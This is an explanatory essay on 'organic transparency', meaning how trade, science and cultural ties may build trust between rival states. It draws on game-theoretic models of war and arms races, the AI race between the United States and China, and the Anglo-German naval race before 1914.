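# Trade, science and culture as sources of trust between rival states: the idea of "organic transparency" and its evidence

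## What the argument claims

Organic transparency is what rival states learn about each other as a by-product of trade, research, travel and shared culture, without any duty to disclose. The idea is part of an older and larger argument that countries with dense ties of this kind are less likely to arm against each other or go to war. For most of its history, the argument concerned armies, navies and, later, nuclear weapons. Since the 2010s, some writers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to the rivalry between the United States and China.

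Two rival governments may each prefer not to build a new weapon because it is expensive, perhaps dangerous to its owner, and makes neither side safer if both have it. Each would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. But neither can see into the other's laboratories, and being the only one without the weapon would be the worst outcome, so each builds it as a precaution. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far more capable than people, describes such arms races as relatively common between states. Babic and Wong (2026) also see the competition between the US and China over AI as a stag hunt, and warn that when communication breaks down, one side may overestimate the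 threat from the other and escalate.

Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. Immanuel Kant gave an early account of it in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Standing armies always look ready for war, he wrote, so other states compete to raise larger ones, until peace costs more than a short war and a ruler attacks to be rid of the expense. In an arms race, each side arms because the other does. But a government that wants its neighbour's territory will arm whatever the neighbour does, and better information about the neighbour will not make it stop. Reassurance can only work on governments that would hold back if they expected the same in return. Trust here means one side's estimate of how likely the other is to hold back if the first side does too.

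### Knowledge without inspection

The obvious way to raise the estimate is verification, which means deliberately checking that a state keeps an agreement, through inspections, declarations, sensors or satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on it heavily. *End of Secrecy* (Florini 1998) explains that member states must declare their chemical weapons and their stocks of compounds that could be used to make them, even when private companies own those stocks. A permanent inspectorate visits chemical plants regularly and can carry out a "challenge" inspection at short notice anywhere on a member's territory.

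Organic transparency is what outsiders learn about a rival state through ordinary dealings such as trade, without inspections or required declarations. Suppose a foreign company has bought solvents for ten years from a chemical plant that no treaty covers. Its buyers know roughly what the plant makes, how much, and which engineers run it. They would notice if half the site closed to visitors or if the plant stopped taking orders. Some of what they learn reaches their own government through the trade press and ordinary conversation, although nobody sent them to look.

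These two kinds of knowledge are limited in different ways. An inspector sees what the agreement lists, and the host may have had time to prepare. In a fictional scenario in James Miller's book *Singularity Rising*, an American president considers letting the United States and China watch each other's AI programmes, but drops the idea on realising that each side would build a fake programme for the other to watch and continue the real one in secret. The buyers at the chemical plant are harder to fool because nobody is staging the plant for them. But they see only what their business involves, and a government will keep a secret weapons laboratory away from foreigners.

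"Organic transparency" is not a standard term. The nearest established one is "ambient transparency", which the political scientist Dan Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, sets beside three other ways in which states learn about possible adversaries:

| Type of transparency | How the information arrives |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | States agree to share it, through forums, treaties or inspections |
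| Coerced | Others force a state to open up, as they did Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Unilateral | A state gathers it with spies and satellites, or releases its own to deter or reassure |
| Ambient | It comes from mass media, trade, travel, universities and non-governmental organisations |

Organic transparency is somewhat narrower than ambient transparency because it covers only information that comes through contact between the two countries, not whatever else the world's media report. Lindley notes that policy makers find ambient sources hard to manipulate. His case studies are about cooperative transparency, but he finds that peacekeeping missions and diplomatic forums add most where ambient information and intelligence are scarce. This suggests that the different kinds of transparency can partly substitute for one another.

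The term "organic transparency" uses the word "transparency" somewhat loosely. Florini defines transparency as deliberately revealing one's actions, which excludes knowledge that leaks out through commerce. Walker, in *Reflections on transparency and international security*, allows a second sense, in which outsiders can see in whether or not the state wants them to. "Organic transparency" relies on this second sense.

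States rely on such patchy knowledge partly because they often refuse to let inspectors in. Access that proves restraint can also expose weaknesses to attack. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let each superpower fly over the other's territory. Florini thinks the refusal made perfect sense because Moscow feared that the Americans would use the flights to pick targets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose work *The Manhattan Trap* draws on, consider this conflict between openness and security a primary cause of the failure of arms control treaties. The matter is unsettled for AI. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether anyone could verify an agreement and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring.

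There is also a deadlock over who should go first. Lindsay (2011) reports in *Defense Transparency* that American officials regularly told China they could not trust it without more transparency, and that the Chinese replied that they could not be transparent without more trust. Trade and research can proceed before the two governments settle this, which is much of their appeal as sources of trust. But either government can cut them off without breaking any promise.

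### Three claims that usually travel together

People who say that trade, science and culture make rival states safer tend to have several mechanisms in mind at once, and it helps to consider each separately.

The first mechanism is interdependence, which means that breaking existing ties would hurt both countries. A war would destroy something each government values, and an arms programme hostile enough to provoke an embargo might do the same, so each has a reason to hesitate. The second is information. Merchants, scientists and travellers bring home knowledge of what the other country can do and what its leaders seem to want, so fewer build-ups start from a false alarm. The third is regard. People who work with foreigners, or grow up on their films and novels, may come to see them as less alien, and politicians then find it harder to rouse the public against them.

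Any of these can be true without the others. Two countries may depend on each other for oil and steel but learn nothing about each other's weapons from that trade, and they may not like each other. A dozen exchange scientists may learn a great deal about a rival's physics even though either government could cancel the exchange with almost no harm to itself, and what they learn may make them more hostile. People may love a rival country's composers even if their own country trades little with it and they know almost nothing about its army.

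Only the claim about information concerns transparency. Evidence that trade gives states more to lose from war doesn't show that trade helps rivals learn about each other, and a warm reception for a touring orchestra shows neither. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for all of them.

The information claim also has its own weakness, since accurate knowledge may be alarming. If a rival really is arming for attack, contact that reveals this will justifiably speed up the other side's arming. Florini adds that transparency shows behaviour but not intent: Americans worry about possible Iranian nuclear weapons but not about British ones, because they believe Britain means them no harm. Lindsay likewise separates information about military capabilities from information about plans to use them, and points out that a clearer view of the balance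 of power can aid coercion as well as trust.

Lindley describes a case in which openness kept the peace by making a threat believable. At the Congress of Vienna in the winter of 1814–15, Russia had occupied Poland and backed Prussia's claim to Saxony, and there was talk of war. On 3 January Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia. The British envoy, Castlereagh, revealed it to the Tsar the next day, and Russia then forced Prussia to back down. Castlereagh disclosed the treaty deliberately, so this is not an example of organic transparency, but it shows that information can prevent a war without reassuring anyone. Less fighting is therefore weak evidence that rivals have come to trust each other.

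The claim that contact builds regard is just as doubtful, because contact can also produce friction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* traces recurrent trouble between Chinese and Western organisations to different assumptions about openness as a political value.

### Where the idea comes from

All three claims appear in early form in a few lines of Book Twenty of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace, because two nations that trade become "reciprocally dependent", one with an interest in buying and the other in selling. He added that commerce had spread knowledge of the customs of all nations, and that comparing them had made people's own habits less ferocious. He meant knowledge of manners and morals, which is very different from knowing the size of a neighbour's army.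 He also did not think that trade improves everyone. He said it unites nations but does not unite individuals in the same way, and that people in a purely commercial country will put a price on every human action.

Kant kept the claim about cost and dropped most of the rest. In the *First Supplement* to his essay on peace, he wrote that the spirit of commerce is "incompatible with war" and sooner or later takes hold in every state. Since money is perhaps the most dependable of a state's powers, he argued, governments are compelled to prevent wars without any moral motive. He was more doubtful about information than his later admirers were. A state that piles up treasure looks as if it is preparing for war, and others might strike first, but Kant thought the danger was reduced because they cannot easily find out how rich it is. He also condemned the use of spies in wartime, because the habit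 would carry over into peace and ruin it. Knowledge gained through ordinary dealings at least avoids that objection.

Richard Cobden, the Manchester manufacturer who led the campaign against Britain's tariffs on imported grain, turned these observations into a political programme in the 1830s and 1840s. He wanted as little contact as possible between governments and as much as possible between peoples, and he expected free trade to draw people together across race, creed and language. Later advocates usually stressed one strand of the argument. The journalist Norman Angell stressed the cost of war in the years before 1914, and the physicist Niels Bohr stressed the value of openness in the first years of nuclear weapons. Few people used the term "transparency" before the 1970s, according to *No appearance, always reality* (Fluck, 2025), though calls for open diplomacy such as Woodrow Wilson's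 are much older.

In the 1970s the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the tradition its modern academic form under the name "complex interdependence". They described societies connected through many channels, including officials of all ranks, private elites and multinational firms as well as foreign ministries. In such a relationship, military security does not automatically outrank other issues, and governments use force less. Of these features, the many channels matter for organic transparency, because each lets people in one country find out about the other. But Keohane and Nye were describing an ideal type, and thought that most real situations fell somewhere between it and a world of states competing for power. The usual illustration is Canada and the United States, which do not fear each other. Their concept does not settle the harder question of whether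 the same channels have any effect between countries that do fear each other.

Governments have sometimes acted on the information claim without naming it. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, notes in *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* that the United States competed fiercely in the early Cold War and the space race but kept channels open where insight into its rival's capabilities was strategically valuable. This is a more hard-headed reason for exchange than friendship, and it doesn't require either side to trust the other beforehand.

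Brian Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) was an early application of the argument to AI. Tomasik thought governments were fairly likely to end up controlling the most advanced AI, and feared that hostility between them, perhaps between the United States and China, would lead them to skimp on safety to win. He listed stronger international institutions, better treaties and better verification as things that might avert such a race. He also listed improved trade, which he counted among the forces that had historically made war less likely, and a tolerant, multicultural outlook that would weaken nationalism. In the extreme case, he argued, if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing. A commenter on the essay's forum version made this point in terms of game theory, writing that an internationalist outlook could change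 how people value the outcomes, so that the race was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Tomasik's list includes the claim about regard, and he at least hints at the claim about cost in his remark on trade. The list does not include organic transparency. He saw the danger that one side might arm in secret but left it to verification, and he never suggested that trade or shared culture would let either country see what the other was building. He also reported an argument that weakens the case for relying on trade. The writer Mike Treder had suggested that nanotechnology would let countries make their own goods and energy, so they would need each other less and have less reason not to attack. Tomasik doubted this because countries would still be desperate to trade knowledge of the technology itself.

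### Four questions for any pair of rivals

Judging whether ties restrained a particular pair of rivals first requires knowing how dense their ties were in trade, investment, students, joint research and travel, and which side would have lost more from a break. Even a large volume of trade gives neither country much reason for caution if both could easily replace it.

Most writing on trade and peace skips the question of what each side learned through its commercial, scientific and cultural ties with the other. For the argument to hold, that knowledge has to concern capabilities or intentions, and it has to come from the ties rather than from spies or inspectors. It also has to reach someone with a say in policy, because even a banker who understands a rival perfectly makes no difference to an arms race if no minister listens.

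Budgets, production and deployments can show whether arming slowed, ideally when compared with what each side had planned before the ties grew. The absence of war can't show this, because two states can avoid fighting for decades while building up weapons the whole time.

Lastly, nuclear deterrence, a shared enemy or a lack of money may explain why two rivals that trade show restraint. Cooperation may also cause openness, rather than result from it. Competition breeds secrecy, as Walker observes, while states that want to cooperate usually open up. He counts the end of the Cold War among the causes of the great expansion of voluntary openness between about 1985 and 1995. Without the dates, a researcher could easily mistake the openness for the cause of the Cold War's end.

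## How ties could prevent a war or a race

Wars are puzzling if governments weigh losses against gains. Both sides lose lives and money by fighting, so they would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why they don't. His model of war as a failed bargain shows how trade and contact could keep the peace in different ways, and another simple model shows how they could slow an arms race.

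### War as a failed bargain

Suppose that two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 100, and that a war over it would cost each of them 10. A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, so it expects a war to be worth 70 on average (80 less the cost of 10) and will not settle for less. B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, so it expects a war to be worth 40 and will concede at most 60, which means that no division satisfies both and they fight.

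Suppose the two states also trade, and a war would destroy trade worth 15 to each. War then costs each side 25, so A will settle for 55 and B will concede up to 75, which makes a deal possible. Alternatively, suppose there is no trade to lose, but years of contact with B's industry lower A's estimate of its chance of winning to 0.65. A will again settle for 55 and B will still concede up to 60, so a deal is possible in this case too.

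| Situation | A accepts no less than | B concedes no more than | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 70 | 60 | War |
| Trade worth 15 to each side | 55 | 75 | Room for a deal |
| Contact lowers A's estimate to 0.65 | 55 | 60 | Room for a deal |

A peaceful deal is possible if the two sides' combined costs of war are at least as large as the gap between their estimates of the odds of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize. Suppose that without ties the gap is worth 30 and the costs are 20. A deal becomes possible if trade raises the costs to 50 or if contact narrows the gap to 15, so interdependence and information can each be enough on their own. Regard for the other side could also help, if people came to count its dead as a cost.

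As at the Congress of Vienna, information doesn't have to be reassuring to prevent this war. If contact convinced B that A's chance of winning was 0.8, B would concede up to 90, and the two would settle between 70 and 90, with B giving up most of the territory to keep the peace. But contact can also push the estimates further apart. If A's visitors found B's army even weaker than they had supposed, and B stayed confident, A might raise its estimate to 0.9 and insist on 80.

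Fearon thought such disagreements needed explaining. Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, each must know things the other doesn't, such as how good its weapons are or how long its public would support a war. Both would gain by pooling what they know. But each wants a better deal for itself, so a weak state is tempted to pretend to be strong, and a state with a secret advantage is tempted to hide it so that the enemy can't prepare. A rival therefore learns very little from a government's own announcements.

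This gives organic transparency an advantage, because a foreign buyer can form an impression of a factory without relying on a government's announcement. But the secrets that matter most in Fearon's account concern military capabilities and the will to fight, which commerce seldom reveals. He also identified a cause of war that better information can't remove. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to convince its rival that it will keep today's bargain once it has the upper hand.

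### Leverage and signals

In the example, trade made room for a deal partly by raising what B would concede from 60 to 75. But A can see that B has more to lose, so it may ask for more. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict*, based an objection to the claim about cost on this point. Trade makes a state less willing to start a dispute, because it might lose the trade, but it also makes the other state less willing to resist, which makes starting a dispute more attractive. Morrow concluded that the net effect is indeterminate.

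One-sided dependence makes the problem worse. If only B would lose the 15, A would still insist on 70, and B would have to give up between 70 and 75 to avoid war. States that control a hub in a shared network can use such leverage deliberately, which scholars call weaponised interdependence.

*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) argues that the fear of losing valuable ties generally doesn't prevent disputes, except minor ones. In its example, A and B compete for $100 and have even chances of winning a war. B's cost of fighting is secret and could be anything from $0 to $40. A offers $30, which is just enough to satisfy a B with the average cost of $20, so any B with a lower cost fights. If each side also has a tie worth $10 that a war would destroy, A knows that B would lose it too and cuts its offer to $20. A gains $10 if B accepts, but the same half of all possible Bs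 still fight.

The example is less conclusive than it looks, because A isn't making its best offer. A's own cost of war is $20. If every value of B's cost is equally likely, A would do better on average by offering $40, which only a quarter of possible Bs would refuse. With the tie, A has $10 of its own to lose, so its best offer is still $40. No B would now refuse that offer, so in this version the tie does prevent wars. A rival can bargain away the pacifying effect of trade, but whether it does depends on how it weighs its own losses, so the question remains about as unsettled as Morrow left it.

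Gartzke and colleagues think that ties keep the peace mainly because states can break them to show their resolve. Suppose that B can cut the tie before the bargaining starts. If B dreads war, it would rather keep the $10 and accept a poor settlement. If B is ready to fight, it expects to lose the money anyway, so it gives up little by cutting the tie first. Cutting the tie therefore shows A that B is ready to fight, and A makes a better offer. This is a costly signal, an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not accept the loss. Mobilising troops can also be a costly signal, but it may start the war it was meant to prevent. Morrow also thought that trade might reduce the risk of escalation by giving states a wider range of such signals.

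*Investing in the Peace* includes the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case. After British and French forces attacked Egypt, the US government began selling pounds on 5 November and warned Britain that it would block access to reserves at the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Washington had shown that it was serious without threatening force. But the sales put far more pressure on Britain than on the United States, so the episode looks at least as much like coercion as signalling.

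A rival also learns from this kind of signal that a state is ready to fight, which is the opposite of reassurance, and sending the signal uses up the tie. Ties can also carry reassuring signals. A government that lets its industry run on a rival's fuel and builds up no reserves leaves itself vulnerable to a fuel cutoff in a war. A government planning an attack would be reluctant to accept that risk, so accepting it is some evidence of peaceful intentions.

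### What leaders expect from trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care less about how much their states trade now than about whether the trade will last. His trade expectations theory, developed most fully in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), predicts that heavy dependence on trade favours peace when leaders expect the trade to continue and war when they expect to lose it.

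Suppose a country gains 30 from trade with a rival if the trade continues, but loses 20 if the rival cuts it off, because its industry has come to rely on imports that it can't replace. A war to seize the supplies would leave it with a net loss of 5. If its leaders think the trade has a 0.9 chance of continuing, peace is worth 27 − 2 = 25, far better than war. If they think the chance is only 0.2, peace is worth 6 − 16 = −10, and war is the smaller loss, though the amount of trade may be the same in both cases. A country with a fifth as much at stake, with 6 to gain and 4 to lose, would value peace at −2 given the same 0.2 chance, and would not attack.

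Copeland's cases include Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japan went to war that December. His theory complicates the claim that information gained through trade helps prevent war. Merchants are often among the first to hear that a foreign government is planning new trade restrictions. If they pass this on, accurate information from ordinary contact may persuade their own government to attack while it still has supplies.

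### An arms race as a problem of trust

The same kind of arithmetic works for arms races. Suppose that each of two states can either hold back from building a weapon or race to build it, and that each values the outcomes as follows:

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back is worth | 4 | 0 |
| Racing is worth | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt, since each state does best by copying its rival. A state's trust in its rival, *t*, is the probability it gives to the rival holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4*t* and racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + *t*. Holding back is the better choice only if *t* exceeds two thirds.

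Now suppose that trade and research ties give each side an even chance of noticing in time to join in if the other races, in which case both get 2. Holding back against a state that races is now worth 1 on average instead of 0, and racing against a state that holds back is worth 2.5 instead of 3. Holding back is then worth 1 + 3*t* overall and racing 2 + 0.5*t*, so the threshold falls to 0.4. A state with trust of 0.5 would have raced without the ties but now holds back, even though it trusts its rival no more than before. Ties may also raise trust, but they can be useful without doing so.

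Half of this effect comes from the state's own visibility. A state that could watch its rival while staying hidden would need trust of 0.5. When both sides are visible, it needs only 0.4, because it can no longer expect to get away with racing. Openness can therefore restrain the state being watched as well as reassure its rival.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first state to build the weapon could dictate terms to the other, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust makes holding back worthwhile. But with an even chance of detection, racing alone is worth only 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Trust then matters again, and holding back is the better choice if trust exceeds two thirds. Trust can make this difference only if the chance of detection is above one third. Where governments see a large prize for coming first,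 goodwill is therefore useless without some way of noticing a race in time, and a visiting scientist who learns about a secret programme two years too late does not help.

### Friction, hostility and noise

Both models assume that contact brings information and little else. Kenneth Waltz was a leading figure in the "realist" school, which explains world politics mainly by states' struggle for security. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that close interdependence also raises the prospect of occasional conflict, because it means close contact. States with no dealings have nothing to fight about, and some of the bloodiest wars, including civil wars, have been between people whose affairs were closely entangled. In Fearon's terms, new ties give states more to bargain over, such as debts, fishing grounds and the treatment of citizens abroad. But neighbours both trade more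 and quarrel more than distant countries, so it is hard to tell from such examples how much of the quarrelling the ties cause. Statistical studies of trade and conflict face the same difficulty.

The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord raised a related objection about openness in a 1999 article. They examined seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. Transparency often made the crisis worse, according to *Too Much Information*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article. Before the Six-Day War of 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics in the press. Reports stressed the more belligerent statements and the divisions in Israeli opinion, and Nasser assumed he could safely draw out the crisis for political gain. There was so much material that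 he could find support for whatever he already believed. In 1898, when Britain and France came close to war over the upper Nile, newspapers in both countries emphasised threats and played down conciliatory remarks.

These cases are only partial evidence against organic transparency. Nasser relied on media reports, and a trader or scientist with years of experience in a country may be better at telling bluster from policy. Finel and Lord also studied only disputes that had become crises, so their sample leaves out any crisis that openness prevented.

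In the trust model, noise could cancel the benefit of seeing what the other side is doing. Suppose each side still has an even chance of spotting a real race, but there is also an even chance that a false alarm sets off a race between two states that were both holding back. Mutual restraint is then worth only 3 on average, and the threshold rises from 0.4 back to two thirds, its level when neither side could see anything. Some of the noise comes from inside governments. Jost (2025) argues in *Lost in Transmission* that bureaucracies can send signals abroad that differ from what the leader meant.

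Clear information can do harm even when it doesn't confirm that a rival is hostile. In a later book, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *the limits of transparency*, Lord warns that information about military capabilities may reveal weakness and encourage strong states to attack weak ones. Lord still considers transparency good for international politics on balance.

### The price of being seen

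Inspections that prove restraint can create the same danger. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) calls this problem the transparency-security trade-off. In the race above, mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each side than a mutual race. If a state expects to lose more than 2 from openness, for example because an enemy would learn where its missiles are, it should refuse, even if openness would certainly end the race.

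Organic transparency carries security risks, though they may seem smaller than those of opening a missile base to visitors. A joint research project can pass on techniques that strengthen a rival's army, and a business traveller may be a spy. A government that worries about these risks will restrict contact and so lose whatever it was learning about the other side.

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study technology with both military and civilian uses. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. Such close inspection also reveals a lot of other information if the technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy.

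*The Manhattan Trap* applies these two tests to AI and argues that a treaty covering all general-purpose AI is unlikely to succeed, because the technology does badly on both. It argues that a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, has a better chance. With current methods, building superintelligence would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see without revealing anything that rivals don't already know. Until someone builds it, no economy or army can depend on it. States could further limit what monitoring exposes by keeping the computers that train the most advanced models away from those that run military AI. According to the paper, however, control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

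Its case for restraint starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. If so, the paper argues, a rival might attack the project before it was finished, even at the risk of war. A system that could defeat other great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy. The paper therefore gives mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these values, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one ninth, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and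 colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

The argument depends mostly on those payoffs. A government that felt sure of winning quickly and controlling the result would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and would be in a prisoner's dilemma instead. The paper also relies much more on satellites than on trade or research. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but not what its computers are doing. Suppliers, engineers and visiting researchers might know more about that, if governments let them in.

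### Waiting for the other side to stop

In the simple race game, a higher chance of detection always lowers the trust that restraint requires. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that this is no longer always true once rivals can wait and watch. They model two competing firms, though they note that the model may also apply to states such as the US and China. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. A more advanced firm earns more, partly at its rival's expense. But while either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

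If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a specific level of technology. At that level, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either firm can stop first and count on the other to follow. When news is slow, a firm that stops falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster until its rival finds out. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if news takes more than 15 units of time on average, both firms may race forever, because neither would gain by stopping alone. With faster news, both eventually stop, but each would like the other to go first.

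Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be irrational and never stop. They define trust as a firm's belief that its rival is rational. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes. When it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, rational firms may either all stop at once or race until disaster.

At this intermediate level, faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. But it also makes it harder for the firms to stop together at an agreed moment. Each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and faster news means it loses less by waiting.

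In the paper's example, a firm that thinks its rival has about an 8 per cent chance of being rational is in the intermediate range as long as news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting for confirmation is too tempting, and every possible outcome is a race to disaster. Below about 0.56 units, going first is worth the risk and stopping becomes possible again. If the firm puts that chance below about 5 per cent, even instant news can't end the race.

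The numbers are only illustrative, and early stopping was not guaranteed in the intermediate range, where racing to disaster was also possible. But the result is a problem for organic transparency, which tends to be slow and patchy. A modest increase in contact between two distrustful rivals could give each a reason to wait for the other to stop, without making either confident enough to stop first. How far this applies to states depends partly on whether they can restart a programme they have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh expect that being able to restart could prolong some races, because each side could threaten to resume. The same threat could support an earlier stop, since a firm that kept racing would know that its rival could start again.

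## Britain and Germany before 1914

When Britain and Germany went to war in August 1914, each was among the other's largest trading partners, and their bankers, scholars and royal families had close ties. They had also just been through a naval arms race. In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Gartzke and Lupu note that political scientists have usually concluded that economic ties failed to keep the peace, but they argue against that view. The naval race is a good test of organic transparency because much of what Britain knew about German shipbuilding came from newspapers, factory visits and businessmen.

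### How close the ties were

In 1913 Germany accounted for 10 per cent of Britain's trade, and Britain for 12 per cent of Germany's. On Gartzke and Lupu's figures, Germany was Britain's largest trading partner among the European great powers, and Britain was Germany's second largest, after Russia. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Germany was Britain's second largest, after India. In *The Economic Relations of the British and German Empires*, Crammond (1914) put their combined share of international trade at 39 per cent and of the world's merchant shipping at 53 per cent.

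Britain and Germany were competitors as well as each other's customers. Between 1902 and 1912, German exports rose from £230 million to £437 million and British exports from £283 million to £487 million, according to Hansard (1913), the official record of debates in Parliament. A writer of the time, quoted in Econbrowser's *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* (2024), thought Germany much less dependent on any single market than in 1900, although its sales to Britain and the British Empire were still growing. But in a war with Britain, the Royal Navy could cut Germany off from its other overseas markets too.

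Germany would have found London's financial services harder to replace than its British customers. British banks guaranteed the bills of exchange that financed much of Germany's overseas trade, and the Lloyd's insurance market covered much of the German merchant fleet. Before the war, Lloyd's representatives told a government committee that Lloyd's would have to compensate German owners for ships that the Royal Navy sank. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) describes how British planners nevertheless saw Germany's dependence on the sea as a weakness and prepared a blockade and economic warfare.

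Personal ties were close too. Kaiser Wilhelm II was a grandson of Queen Victoria and a first cousin of King George V. Many British scientists and philosophers had trained at German universities, and the imperialist Cecil Rhodes left money for German students to attend Oxford, hoping that educational ties would help make war impossible. But admiration did not always lead to restraint. Wilhelm traced his wish for a fleet of his own to boyhood visits to the British warships at Portsmouth and Plymouth.

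### What Norman Angell argued

In 1909 the journalist Norman Angell paid to publish a pamphlet about the Anglo-German arms rivalry, which he expanded the next year into *The Great Illusion*. The book sold two million copies in 25 translations, according to McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace*. The illusion was the belief that a modern nation could enrich itself by conquest. Angell argued that if a German army looted the Bank of England, it would destroy the credit on which German banks also depended, and the German general would lose his own savings.

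Angell argued that war was irrational but that widespread, naive beliefs could still cause it, as the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out. He said he would not cut Britain's military budget while other countries still believed that conquest was profitable. Yet many people remember him as saying that trade had made war impossible, a charge that Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, calls a standard criticism.

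The outbreak of war therefore doesn't refute Angell, and its ruinous cost to the victors fits his argument fairly well. But his argument also exposes a weakness in the claim about cost. Trade can make war expensive without preventing it if governments misjudge the expense or are fighting for something other than wealth. Angell hoped to correct the misjudgement by persuasion, but his book, though a bestseller, did not do so in four years.

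### The naval race

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, designed the navy laws of 1898 and 1900, which set the size of the future fleet and a timetable for building it. Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three that Britain had. He thought this would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power. The official case for the 1900 law was partly that Germany needed to protect its growing sea trade, so here trade was an argument for arming.

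In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose speed and guns made all earlier battleships outdated, including Britain's own. Germany could now compete in a new class of ship in which Britain had only a small lead. A German law of 1906 provided for three such ships a year, and another in 1908 raised the rate to four for the next four years. Bönker notes that until well after 1906, British naval planners worried more about France and Russia.

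In the winter of 1908–09, the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, concluded that Germany was secretly building warships ahead of its timetable. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. The Admiralty now asked for six, and ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public campaign under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government ordered eight. Spending on new ships rose from £7.4 million in 1908–09 to £13.1 million in 1910–11, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial Haldane Mission*. New taxes helped to pay for the increase.

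German naval leaders were slow to accept that Britain could afford the arms race. Vice-Admiral Eduard von Capelle (1911) still maintained in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* that England was less able than Germany to sustain one, although Britain's taxes and naval budgets were public. His mistake is evidence that even readily available information may not change the minds of people whose plans depend on the opposite being true.

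In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, who had studied at Göttingen, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Worried businessmen on both sides had started the negotiations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Haldane Mission*. Albert Ballin, head of the Hamburg-America shipping line, had been trying since 1909 to bring the two countries' naval experts together. These efforts were probably the most direct way commercial ties affected the naval race, but they only got the two governments talking. Britain wanted Germany to slow its naval building, while Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a future war. Tirpitz could block any concession, and Germany passed another navy law that year.

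The race then slowed. The 1908 law already provided for a drop to two large ships a year from 1912, and the new law added only three more battleships in all. Germany was also short of money and approved large increases in its army in 1912 and 1913. Winston Churchill, now head of the Admiralty, publicly proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building battleships, three times. The International Churchill Society (2015) regards the offers as sincere, while Bönker dismisses such talk as propaganda. When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

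It is hard to credit trade with the slowdown in German naval building, because commercial ties were dense both when Germany sped up in 1908 and when it slowed down in 1912. German finances, the army's needs and Britain's naval lead had changed much more between those years.

### Accurate reports and a false alarm

Anyone could read the German navy laws, so Britain had more information about its rival's plans than most states have in an arms race. It still overestimated the German fleet and built more ships in response. In early 1909 officials expected Britain to have 18 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. They expected Germany to have 13 if it kept to its timetable, but feared it would have 17 and thought 21 possible; it actually had ten.

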